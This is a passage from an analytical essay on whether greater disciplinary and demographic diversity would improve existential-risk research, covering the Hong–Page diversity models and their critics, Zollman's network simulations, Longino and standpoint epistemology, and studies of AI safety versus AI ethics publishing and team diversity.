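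Bostrom's approach also represents only one part of philosophy. Cremer and Kemp trace it to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Recruiting philosophers from other traditions would therefore widen the field's ideas too, even if the number of philosophers stayed the same.

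### The disciplines critics miss

The disciplines critics most often name as underrepresented are disaster studies, history, anthropology, political science, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. All five are scarce in the literature, though to different degrees.

Jehn and colleagues found no paper that explicitly treats war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have studied such wars for decades. The governance cluster includes work on international institutions, but the cluster's share of the literature has declined steadily. Anthropology is harder to find. One exception is medical anthropologist Christos Lynteris's work on the origins of protective face masks during a plague in Manchuria in 1910–11.

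Existential-risk research uses history mostly as a source of examples. Few papers draw on research into how past societies collapsed, or use Seshat, a database for comparing past societies statistically. One paper that relies on history surveyed famines, wars and pandemics, and concluded that past societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating symptoms in ways that served their elites. Thought experiments can't provide this kind of evidence about how people behave in disasters.

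Some of the scarcity may come from the way the team built its clusters. The team couldn't place some documents, in some cases only because OpenAlex had no reference lists for them. These included many books, which historians and political theorists write more often than engineers do. The team left out, for example, a book on existential risk in peace and conflict studies, a chapter on societal collapse, and Cremer and Kemp's critique. Other researchers may be missing because they already had their own field. Scholars of nuclear war, for example, were at work long before anyone used the term "existential risk".

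Cremer and Kemp give the most detailed account of what one missing discipline, the study of science and technology, could contribute. They argue that leading writers on existential risk tend to treat technological progress as nearly unstoppable. Bostrom, for instance, has conjectured that if development continues, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Scholars of science and technology largely reject this determinism because their case studies show people choosing between technologies for social reasons. Early industrial water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners switched to steam, partly because they could put the engines in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers.

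Another of their examples is weather modification, a technology that governments gave up. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banning hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that restraint is possible, but weather modification was never a decisive weapon, so governments gave up little by banning it. Defenders of the deterministic view can reply that competition would make it much harder to abandon a technology that promised a large military advantage, as advanced AI might.

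### One harvest failure in two regions

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. An example with invented figures shows how this can change an analysis.

Regions A and B each have 10 million people, who eat 2 million tonnes of grain a year and normally grow all of it. A drought then cuts each harvest by 30%, or 600,000 tonnes. Region A has 1 million tonnes in store, so it can make up the loss and have 400,000 tonnes left. Region B has only 100,000 tonnes in store, enough for about 18 days, so it is 500,000 tonnes short, a quarter of what its people eat in a year.

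The two regions face the same hazard and have the same exposure, since 10 million people in each depend on the failed harvest, but they differ in vulnerability. Vulnerability can also differ within a region. Suppose B imports 400,000 tonnes, which reduces its shortage to 100,000 tonnes. If everyone shares the loss, each person eats 5% less. If prices rise and only the poorest fifth eat less, they lose a quarter of their food.

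Responses can also create danger. Suppose A's government fears a second drought and refills its stores by buying the 400,000 tonnes that B was going to import. If nobody else has grain to sell, B's shortage returns to 500,000 tonnes. A's government has acted prudently for its own people, but its purchase leaves B's people hungry.

An analyst who worked from a list of hazards might estimate the annual chance of losing 30% of the harvest, in both regions A and B, as 2% from drought, 1% from crop disease and 0.1% from a volcanic eruption. Storing another 500,000 tonnes of grain would let B get through any one of these, though its annual chance of a failed harvest would stay at about 3.1%. Perfectly drought-proof crops would cut that chance to about 1.1%, but a crop disease could still starve B. Judged by the hazard estimates alone, the two regions would seem to be in equal danger and drought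 would seem to be the priority.

The list-maker can reasonably reply that an analyst can estimate the chance of famine in B instead of the chance of drought, and that a careful estimate would take the empty stores into account. Ord also allows for "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. The four-part division therefore mainly helps analysts avoid forgetting something, and Cremer and Kemp accept that it makes risk assessment harder. It also matters less for the most extreme hazards. If all harvests failed for ten years, A's stores would only delay the famine.

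The habit of starting from hazards is also older than the philosophers' involvement. Sundaram and Mani describe it as typical of the "concerned scientists", including nuclear physicists, who warned about catastrophe before the field had a name. These scientists might, for example, trace a single chain from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the upper atmosphere and famine. So the shortage of disaster researchers may explain the habit better than the presence of philosophers does.

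Engineers in the food-security cluster have since moved away from hazard lists, although the field has not become a branch of disaster studies. They use the term "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" for any event that darkens the sky, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, and then ask how people could still eat. A related term, "global catastrophic food failure", covers any shock that cuts the world's food supply by at least 5% over a period of years. Both terms define a catastrophe by its effects, as a disaster researcher might. A field can therefore arrive at a missing discipline's insights without recruiting from it, though recruiting may be quicker.

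### AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics research, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, draws heavily on science and technology studies, one of the disciplines that critics say is scarce in existential-risk research. Working closely with AI ethics researchers would give AI safety researchers ready access to that discipline, but two recent studies suggest that such collaboration is limited.

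Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for keywords associated with AI safety or AI ethics. A language model then checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers, of which only 9.5% used keywords from both lists. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

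This figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller present it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the authors in their network had done some of both. Two exclusive specialists from opposite sides couldn't have written a paper together, because it would appear on both their records, so the calculation presumably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards. Writing a paper together also makes two people more likely to be classified on the same side. If each has only two papers, the shared one is half of the evidence about where they belong. Roytburg and Miller's comparison with randomised networks doesn't correct for this effect.

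Roytburg and Miller's evidence that the link between the two groups is fragile is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random. Almost any two groups in this network would therefore depend on a few well-connected people. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% for shuffled labels. This is a better measure, and it suggests a real but moderate separation.

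Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation partly to two disagreements. Many ethics researchers think speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers can find demands for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Race came up in 8 of the 2,182 safety papers, and none of them named Black communities.

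These contrasts follow partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. Other findings depend less on the definitions. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, which can miss harms that appear only when people use a system. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, described racial harm as a safety issue.

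Neither study counted citations, so safety researchers may read and use ethics papers more than these results suggest. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations as an ambiguous sign of influence. Both studies cover only conferences, which leaves out the forums where much technical safety work appears. Their "safety" category is also broader than existential-risk research, since it includes work on preventing people from misusing today's systems.

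### Testing whether a missing discipline matters

Counting disciplines can't show whether a missing one would change the field's conclusions. A direct test would give several teams the same evidence about a catastrophe and the same amount of time to recommend a response. Some teams would include only the kinds of people the field already employs, and others would add a disaster researcher or a historian. Teams of the same kind might also disagree, so recommendations would have to differ more between the two kinds of team than within each kind to show an effect.

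Different recommendations would not necessarily be better. To find out which were better, the organisers could give each team descriptions of past droughts, with place names and dates removed, and ask them to predict how many people died. If adding disaster researchers didn't improve the predictions, the case for recruiting them would be weaker. Better predictions would still be only indirect evidence about human extinction, because there are no past cases to check.

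A test with a fixed question could also miss the main benefit of adding a discipline, because a historian might think the question was wrong. Each team should therefore list the dangers it thinks are worth studying before seeing the evidence. Judges who didn't know which team had written which list could then check whether the mixed teams had included plausible dangers that the others left out.

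## When varied groups reason better than uniform ones

Cremer and Kemp's claim that a more varied field would reason better rests on models by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Philosophers of science have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In all these theories, variety helps only under certain conditions, and some of the theories require people to find out eventually who was right. That is impossible with human extinction, because if it happens, nobody will be left to check, and if it doesn't, the danger may still have been real.

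### Averaging estimates

Suppose several people estimate a number and the group adopts the average of their answers. Statisticians often measure error as the squared distance between an answer and the truth, which gives large mistakes extra weight. By this measure, the group's error always equals the average of its members' errors minus the variance of their estimates. The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem and summarises it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity".

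Here are three groups estimating a quantity whose true value is 10:

| Estimates | Group's answer | Average individual error | Variance | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6, 10, 17 | 11 | 21.67 | 20.67 | 1 |
| 15, 18, 21 | 18 | 70 | 6 | 64 |

Members of the second group are on average much worse than those of the first, but their mistakes nearly cancel out because one guessed too low and another too high. Members of the third group also disagree with each other, but this hardly helps because they all guessed too high.

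The equation is arithmetically true for any set of numbers, so an average is never worse than the typical member of the group. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), this weaker result also holds for many other ways of measuring error. But an average can be worse than the best member, as in the second group, where the person who said 10 was exactly right. For a related reason, a LessWrong post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to using the equation to argue for deferring to majority opinion.

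Adding variety does not always reduce the error either. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the average error and the variance depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the person who said 17 had said 29, the variance would have risen from 20.67 to about 101, but the group's error would have risen too, from 1 to 25. Romaniega criticises Page for telling students in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike, but adds that Page is more careful in one of his books, where he warns against choosing a group for its variety alone.

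A second formula from Page's slides is more useful for judging a research field, because it separates the errors people share from those they make independently. For a group of *n* people, the expected error is the square of their average bias, plus their average variance divided by *n*, plus (*n* − 1)/*n* times their average covariance, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. With no bias and an average variance of 20, ten people who err independently would have an expected group error of 2. If their average covariance were 10, the error would be 11, and with a thousand such people it would still be slightly above 10. Hiring people whose mistakes are unrelated therefore keeps reducing the error for longer than hiring more people who learned the subject from the same books.

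A weather service can use this formula because it learns every day which forecasters were wrong together. Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction can observe how much they disagree, but not how far their average is from the truth. If the true value in the example were 30 instead of 10, the estimates 6, 10 and 17 would have the same variance, but the group's squared error would be 361. So wide disagreement among experts is not evidence that their average is accurate, and close agreement may only mean that they share a bias. Averaging also can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, because there are no estimates to average.

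### Diverse problem-solvers and the best ones

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied a different task, in which a group searches for the best solution to a problem. They asked whether an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants should hire the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random, and concluded that the random group does better under some conditions.

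They first showed this with a simulation. The possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "agent" was a search rule made up of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its current point, the agent checked the points that many steps ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. Agents worked in turn, each starting where the last had stopped, until they were all stuck at the same point.

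With step lengths of up to 12, the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, while ten random agents reached 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the gap was wider, at 93.52 for the best agents and 96.08 for the random ones. The best agents had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places, while a random group usually included an agent that could move on. When Hong and Page doubled the groups to 20 agents, the random group's advantage shrank because the larger group of top agents was itself more varied.

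The agents in the random group were also nearly as able as the best agents. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a varied group of poor researchers would beat a uniform group of excellent ones.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem with four conditions:

1. No agent ever makes a solution worse.
2. No agent can always find the best solution alone.
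3. Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can make an improvement.
4. One agent is better on average than all the others.

Lu Hong and Scott Page modeled agents drawn at random from a pool, where the same agent could be drawn many times. They proved that, for some group size, a randomly drawn group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the top performers from a larger draw.

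### Thompson's objection and the replies

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions have equal value. One agent is stuck at either of them, and the other two can only swap one for the other, so all three together do no better than the first alone. The theorem needs the further condition that no two solutions are equally good.

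To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagined choosing among six agents by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one copy of each agent, and by the third condition all six together always find the best solution. The best fifty agents from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best agent, who, by the second condition, sometimes fails. The "diverse" group wins because it contains every agent, including the best one, while its rival contains only copies of the best one. In practice, an employer can't hire copies of one applicant, and people working together can divide up a task.

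Thompson also found that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation, because the simulation violates the theorem's third condition. When step lengths go up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest lies within the next 20 points. She reproduced the simulation's results but attributed them to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. When she chose groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She added that the measure could as easily be called "hostility", since it counts how often two agents disagree. No one, she argued, would then conclude that teams should consist of people who dislike each other.

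Hong and Page's diversity measure may explain part of this result. It compares two agents' rules position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although both contain the same three step lengths. Ten agents can get the maximum score with only ten different step lengths, whereas ten random agents typically use about 16 of the 20. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends Hong and Page's interpretation against Thompson's and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses most of her criticisms as wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and attributes them to a misunderstanding of how social scientists use mathematics. It accepts, however, that her point about randomness is valuable.

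Neither reply makes the theorem a reliable guide to hiring. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models can't show when. The answer depends partly on how rugged the problem is, meaning how unpredictably the value changes from one solution to the next. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that groups of experts tend to think alike on all but the most rugged problems, but that random groups have the advantage in variety only if the problem is rugged enough and there are many possible ways to search. Skill counts for more on a smooth problem, where good solutions are usually close to other good ones.

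Romaniega reversed Hong and Page's result with small changes to their assumptions. He let one member of the diverse group make one kind of mistake, and had the group stop when two agents kept reversing each other's changes. Under these assumptions, the able group always outperforms the diverse one. His conclusion follows from his assumptions as directly as Hong and Page's does from theirs. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from Hong and Page. A coach picking a relay team should choose the fastest runners, but their model shows that choosing the best individuals is not by definition the right approach to every task.

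### When both ability and variety count

In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz built a simpler model that avoids the identical copies. The model has, say, 20 possible skills, and each problem can be solved with some of them. A problem is harder when fewer skills work on it. In one example, two teammates have two skills each, and each relevant skill gives its owner a 50% chance of making progress.

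In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, if only one of 20 skills is useful for a problem, a team whose members have the same two skills succeeds 7.5% of the time, and a team with four different skills succeeds 10% of the time. If all 20 skills are useful, both teams succeed about 94% of the time. If the strength of the identical teammates' skills rises from 50% to 70%, they beat the varied team on the easiest problems, succeeding 99% of the time, but still do worse on the hardest, succeeding 9.1% of the time. Geller and Misiurewicz don't claim that real teams behave this way, and they note that greater ability always helps if nothing else changes.

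They also adapted the model to defence against an attacker, which resembles existential risk more closely because humanity has to survive every danger, not just solve one problem. Suppose there are 20 possible lines of attack, and each of two guards can cover ten, with a 70% chance of stopping an attack on any line they cover. If both guard the same ten, they stop 91% of attacks there and none elsewhere, or 45.5% of random attacks overall. If they divide the 20 between them, they stop 70%. With two simultaneous attacks, the chances of stopping both are about 20% and 49% respectively. By analogy, a field whose members all study the same few dangers may protect people less than one that covers more dangers less thoroughly. However, this is an argument for dividing up the work, which people with similar backgrounds could also agree to do.

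In Hong and Page's model, the agents can also always tell which of two solutions is better. Romaniega lists this among the assumptions and adds that a group in the model never ends in disagreement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* makes the same point about models of science, in which researchers with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach, although real scientists sometimes disagree. An engineer can test a new engine design and keep it if it uses less fuel, but someone who thinks that slowing AI development would reduce the risk of extinction can't show a sceptical colleague the improvement. The colleague may undo the step, and the varied group may then keep arguing over it when a uniform group would at least have acted.

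This objection is weaker for the smaller questions that make up much of the field's work. Researchers can measure how much food seaweed farms produce, check a calculation of how long soot stays in the air, or test whether an AI system follows instructions that are new to it. On these questions, someone with an unfamiliar method can show that it works.

In *Making the Difference*, Page distinguishes the benefit of combining tools from that of holding a portfolio, and attributes the gains in problem-solving to combining tools. Combining tools works only if people can recognise an improvement, which is difficult for extinction risk because feedback is lacking. A portfolio of projects can help without anyone knowing which project mattered. A grain store, for example, feeds people whether or not its advocates won the argument. The lack of feedback therefore weakens the case made in the *Statement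 on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* for spreading effort across projects less than it weakens Cremer and Kemp's appeal to Hong and Page.

### Communities that settle too early

Variety can also disappear as people learn from each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist chooses between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new method that may be better. Scientists use whichever method they currently believe is better, and they revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

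Zollman found that communities in which everyone sees everyone else's results settle on an answer faster, but are wrong more often, than communities in which each scientist hears from only a few others. This happens because early results can be misleading by chance. If a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, a trial of the new one on ten patients will still produce fewer than five successes about 26% of the time. If several early trials go badly and everyone hears about them, everyone may return to the old treatment, and then no new evidence appears that could correct the mistake. In a loosely connected community, scientists who haven't heard about those trials keep testing the new treatment.

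One of Zollman's examples is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a large study reported finding no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that sparse communication helps only when the question is hard, for instance when the two methods being compared are almost equally good and there are few scientists.

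Later simulations had similar results. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites several studies in which groups with fewer links did better on complex tasks. Wu's simulations in *Better than best* (2024) showed that groups whose members sometimes adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that people of different ability should work side by side, but people with similar knowledge should cluster together because clustering keeps the network's knowledge varied for longer.

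These results complicate the case for hubs. Researchers who live in the same few cities and read each other's drafts learn faster, but they may also discard an idea together before anyone has tested it properly. If Gomez and Lazer's result applies to research fields, a centre for disaster studies in one country and a centre for philosophy in another might preserve more ideas than one large institute that mixes the two. However, none of this requires differences in gender or race. Zollman's scientists can be alike in every way except in whom they hear from, so his argument favours scattering researchers and limiting communication between some of them.

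Premature agreement about extinction risks is more dangerous because no trials will correct an early consensus. But in Zollman's simulations, the scattered community does better because somebody's results eventually persuade the others. Without results, scattering would preserve disagreement without settling it. It would still help if most people were wrong about which danger was greatest, because a few would be working on the right one.

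### Longino on criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino's account of objectivity relies less on finding out who was right. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that observations support a theory only in combination with background assumptions. One of her examples is chipped stones from early human sites, which were not enough on their own to show how they had been used. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting weapons, while others, who assumed that women's gathering mattered more, thought they might have been tools for preparing plants.

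People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. Longino therefore regards objectivity as a feature of communities, which achieve it by exposing their assumptions to criticism from people who do not share them. She set out four requirements, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). There must be public places for criticism, members must change their views in response to it, everyone must be able to appeal to shared standards, and intellectual authority must be roughly equal, so that no view wins just because its supporters have more power.

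By Longino's requirements, existential-risk research has obvious weaknesses. It has no journal of its own, some of its writing circulates privately, and a few donors have far more influence than anyone else. But it has an open forum, where some commenters on *Democratising Risk* changed their minds. These requirements are easier to check than the claim that a different group would have found more risks, because one can see whether critics were published and answered.

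Adding one outsider could improve a group's reasoning. A group that took technological progress for granted might never question Bostrom's view that lasting stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, but an ecologist could, and so could a philosopher from another tradition. Longino's account calls for people with different assumptions, so demographic variety matters to it only where it brings in such people.

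One difficulty is deciding whose criticism counts. A community that welcomes every point of view would have to make room for people who deny that pandemics are dangerous, or who think some races don't deserve saving. Longino can answer that critics must meet shared standards and respond to criticism, so someone who repeats a refuted claim loses the right to a hearing. This works if the standards are fair, but standards written by the field's existing members may exclude the outsiders the field most needs.

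The lack of feedback on extinction is less of a problem for Longino's theory than for the others, because a community can examine its assumptions without ever learning the outcome. But this examination can't guarantee that the remaining views are true, since ten critics from ten countries might all fail to question an assumption that nearly every human being shares.

### Standpoint epistemology

Standpoint epistemologists go further than Longino and claim that some social positions give better access to certain truths. Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because those who benefit from an arrangement have little reason to notice how it works. She called the result "strong objectivity" because researchers would have to examine their own position as critically as their subject.

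Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, illustrated the idea with the heroine of Barbara Neely's detective novels, a Black domestic worker. She has to understand her white employers' habits and moods to keep her job, while they need to know almost nothing about her. They also talk freely in front of her because they hardly notice her. Knowing both their world and her own helps her solve crimes.

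Most standpoint epistemologists distinguish a social position from a standpoint. People are usually born into a position or pushed into one, but they achieve a standpoint by thinking critically, often together, about how that position shapes what they and others know. In Wells-Jensen's example of a fire in a dark building, a blind person knows from experience how to get out without seeing. A standpoint would also include understanding why architects and emergency planners design for people who can see. Disabled people developed that understanding largely through political campaigning. A blind person who has never thought about the question may lack it, and a sighted person can learn some of it by listening.

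Standpoint theory is often criticised for treating groups as uniform. Women do not share a single view of nuclear war, and a surgeon in Lagos may have more in common with a surgeon in London than with a farmer in the north of her own country. Black feminists raised a version of this objection against white feminists who wrote about "women's experience" as if all women lived as they did. Wylie accepted the objection in "Why Standpoint Matters" (2003), rejecting both the idea that social groups have a fixed nature and the idea that marginalised people automatically know better. She argued that whether a social position brings an advantage depends on the question and has to be established case by case.

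Wylie's version is more plausible, but it offers less to people who want to reform a research field. If people have to achieve a standpoint, an institute can't acquire one merely by appointing someone of a particular nationality. And if the advantage depends on the question, critics need to say which questions about extinction it applies to.

Varied groups are most likely to reason better about vulnerability and response. People who have lived through famine may know who stops eating first, which officials steal grain, and when neighbours stop sharing, and researchers can check much of this against past disasters. Standpoint epistemology has less to offer on how likely an AI system is to escape human control, since nobody has lived through that. Even there, people who have been mistreated by a powerful institution might be quicker to ask who would control the system, though no outcome will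 show whether this was the right question.

### From varied thinking to varied people

Most of these theories concern cognitive diversity, so critics who cite them in favour of demographic diversity need a further argument linking the two. Hong and Page distinguish cognitive diversity, which they call "functional", from "identity" diversity, which includes differences in demographics, culture and training. Their model covers only functional diversity. They find it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence how people approach problems, but they warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust.

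For varied backgrounds to improve a group's reasoning, background must affect how people think about the subject, the differences must survive education and selection, and colleagues must listen to the people who think differently. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a field's usual recruits know something useful about how societies cope with famine, compared with 30% of people from countries that have recently had one. Five usual recruits have a 41% chance of including at least one such person, and five recruits from those countries have an 83% chance. But if the field hires only people who have the usual degree and the usual views, the share among recruits from those countries may also fall to 10%, which would cancel the benefit of wider recruitment.

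According to *Making better decisions in groups*, identity diversity can also help even if newcomers have no special knowledge, because people unlike us make us reconsider our own position. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reports generally positive effects of functional diversity and mixed effects of demographic diversity in real groups.

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three concepts of diversity. A group has egalitarian diversity if its members are spread evenly across categories, representative diversity if it matches a reference population, and normic diversity if its members differ from whatever people treat as the norm. In a field where the norm is a white man from Britain or America, an institute staffed entirely by Kenyan women would have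 high normic diversity. It would have no egalitarian diversity of gender or nationality, and it would not be representative of the world's population.

The arguments for diversity rely on different concepts of it. Hong and Page's model supports a spread of methods, which is closest to the egalitarian sense. Standpoint epistemology supports including people who have been outside the norm, and the argument about legitimacy supports representation. Evidence that one kind of diversity improves decisions is therefore not evidence that the others do, and a field could improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

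Existential-risk research can hire directly for the methods it knows it lacks, as some of its defenders propose. But critics mainly worry about dangers and methods that nobody in the field has thought of. An institute can't advertise for those, so recruiting people with very different life experiences is a reasonable gamble.

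## Whether who does research changes what gets studied

Studies of inventors and academics suggest that people's backgrounds affect which subjects they choose. The evidence that mixed teams do better work is much weaker. Almost none of these studies concern research on human extinction.

### Choice of subject

The most cited evidence comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Koning describes the work in *Too few women get to invent* (The Conversation). The team ran the text of 441,504 patents through US National Library of Medicine software that labels medical documents by subject and by patients' sex. In 34 of the 35 years, mostly male teams produced hundreds more inventions for men's needs than for women's. Mostly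 female teams favoured women's needs every year but were few. Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%.

The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of men's patents focused on women's health, the share for women would be 13.5%, and most of their patents would still be about something else. In the 2019 working paper *Female Inventors and Inventions*, the female-focused share of all biomedical patents rose from about 9.5% in the 1970s to about 13.5% at the end of the period. The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. In the working paper it was 19% for teams that included any women and 26% for teams that a woman led, which fits the idea that inventors follow their own interests more when they control the agenda.

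Koning and his colleagues found the same tendency within narrow disease areas, including atrial flutter, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. One alternative explanation, that employers steer women into specialities such as gynaecology, would not account for this.

Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, looked for a similar pattern across American research. They studied 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019, with 1.6 million first authors. They inferred gender from names and estimated race from surnames, using census data. If 70% of people with a surname were Black and 30% were white, each author with that surname counted as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a white one. Software sorted the articles in health and the social sciences into 500 topics.

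Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial discrimination and African American culture, Latino authors about immigration and political identity, and women about gender-based violence, pregnancy and nursing. White authors were spread more evenly across topics, though Kozlowski and colleagues note that this is expected of the largest group. They also estimated that if American authors had matched the 2010 census by race and gender, over 40 years there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health.

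Kozlowski and colleagues call this estimate coarse. It assumes that the missing researchers would have chosen topics in the same proportions as the women and minority researchers who entered research, some of whom may have done so because they cared about those topics. The detailed topic analysis also leaves out physics, engineering and computer science, where a link between identity and subject is harder to imagine.

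### When women arrived on campus

A correlation between who researchers are and what they study can't show whether changing the people would change the research. Truffa and Wong (2025) came closer to an experiment in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women, at different times and mostly for financial reasons. They compared changes in research at universities that had just begun admitting women with changes over the same years at other universities. This helps separate the effect of admitting women from that of the women's movement, which affected every campus.

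Truffa and Wong studied all-male universities that began admitting women. Three to six years after the switch, women made up 28% of the graduating class on average, and the universities published 44% more papers on gender-related subjects. The absolute increase was small, with 79 additional female students leading to about one extra gender-related paper a year.

The changing gender mix of the faculty explained only 6% of the increase. Men made up 88% of researchers beforehand, and the researchers who were already there published 57% more gender-related papers a year than before. Truffa and Wong found several likely reasons. Universities added courses on gender, psychologists who used students as experimental subjects now had women to study, and some men began writing papers with female colleagues.

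This partly supports the critics of existential-risk research, because the people around a researcher did affect what he studied. But it undermines the idea that only people from a missing group will study what that group cares about. The same Oxford philosophers might choose different problems if they had different students or co-authors.

### Novelty

Critics also hope that newcomers will have unusual ideas. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, tested this on about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They counted the pairs of concepts, such as "HIV" and "monkeys", that each thesis was the first to connect. Students whose gender or race was underrepresented in their discipline made more new connections, but later researchers took up those made by women and non-white students less often.

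Among students whose theses were equally novel and influential, those of an underrepresented race had about 25% lower odds of becoming research faculty, and those of an underrepresented gender had about 5% lower odds. If existential-risk research works the same way, recruiting people with unfamiliar ideas would have little effect unless others in the field used those ideas.

Later studies have not consistently found that women's work is more novel. In *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) scored the novelty of 279,424 biomedical theses by the share of each thesis's pairs of biological terms that were rare. Women's theses scored lower than men's, and theses with female advisers scored lower than those with male advisers. The gap between women's and men's theses was smaller at top universities.

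The choice of measure may explain much of the conflict. Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (*The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, 2026) applied two measures to 261,452 solo-authored papers by American scholars. Men's papers combined concepts in more surprising ways, while women's papers cited more surprising combinations of journals, which usually meant drawing on distant disciplines. Women's lead on the second measure was about five times men's lead on the first. Women's papers appeared in less prestigious journals than equally innovative papers by men.

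Biliotti and colleagues conclude that women and men innovate differently, but neither group is more innovative overall. Their findings on references are relevant because critics accuse existential-risk research of ignoring whole disciplines. They did not find less innovation by women in philosophy, mathematics or economics. However, they inferred gender from names and kept only names that were probably white or Hispanic. An average over a quarter of a million papers is also weak evidence of whether a particular recruit will read disaster studies.

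### Mixed teams

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the largest reviews of whether mixed teams perform better, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They published their method before they had the results, searched in 13 languages, and combined 2,638 findings from 615 reports. A correlation of 0 would mean that a team's diversity doesn't help predict its performance, and they decided beforehand to treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as too small to matter.

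| Kind of diversity | Main examples | Results | Average correlation | Range for most settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, race, nationality | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education, values | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | Role in the organisation, length of service | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three average correlations are positive but tiny. With a correlation of 0.042, a team with more job-related diversity than average has about a 51% chance of also performing better than average, compared with 50.4% for demographic diversity. Judging by the ranges in the last column, which should contain about 80% of the true correlations, diversity probably helps noticeably in some settings and harms noticeably in others.

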